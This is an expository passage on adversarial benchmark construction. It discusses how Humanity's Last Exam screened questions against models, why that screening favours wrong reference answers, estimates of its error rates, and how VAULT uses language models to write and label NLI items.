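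Contributors entered questions on a website, which tested each one on several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, and expert reviewers then cut these down in two stages. The models available at the launch all scored below 10%, partly because some of them had been used to screen the questions. Newer models have scored far higher.

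The screening also selects for questions with wrong reference answers, by the same mechanism as in Adversarial NLI. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers, nearly all of those would get past the models. They would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%, before expert review.

Reviewers can remove such questions only if they have time to check the answers, and their instructions did not require a full check if it would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers later estimated expert disagreement at around 18% for questions on biology, chemistry and health. If a fifth of the answers in a subject are wrong, a model that answered every question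 correctly would score about 80%, and a model would have to match some of the wrong answers to score higher.

Humanity's Last Exam resembles a single round of dynamic adversarial collection. Contributors saw how live models answered and could revise their questions, but nobody trained a new model on the results and asked the contributors to write questions that would defeat it. The exam therefore shows what one group of models could not do around the end of 2024, but not whether training on those failures would fix them or what specialists would find to challenge the repaired model. The clips in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also come from one-off screening, but nobody wrote them for that purpose.

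Language models have also replaced human writers. *VAULT* (2025) uses Llama 4 Scout to write NLI hypotheses intended to fool a RoBERTa model, and three language models check the labels. A pair passes the strictest filter only if all three agree. This makes it practical to run new rounds often. But the three models may misread the same sentences in the same way, and then wrong labels would pass even the strictest filter. The writing model will also produce its own patterns, which could become new artefacts.
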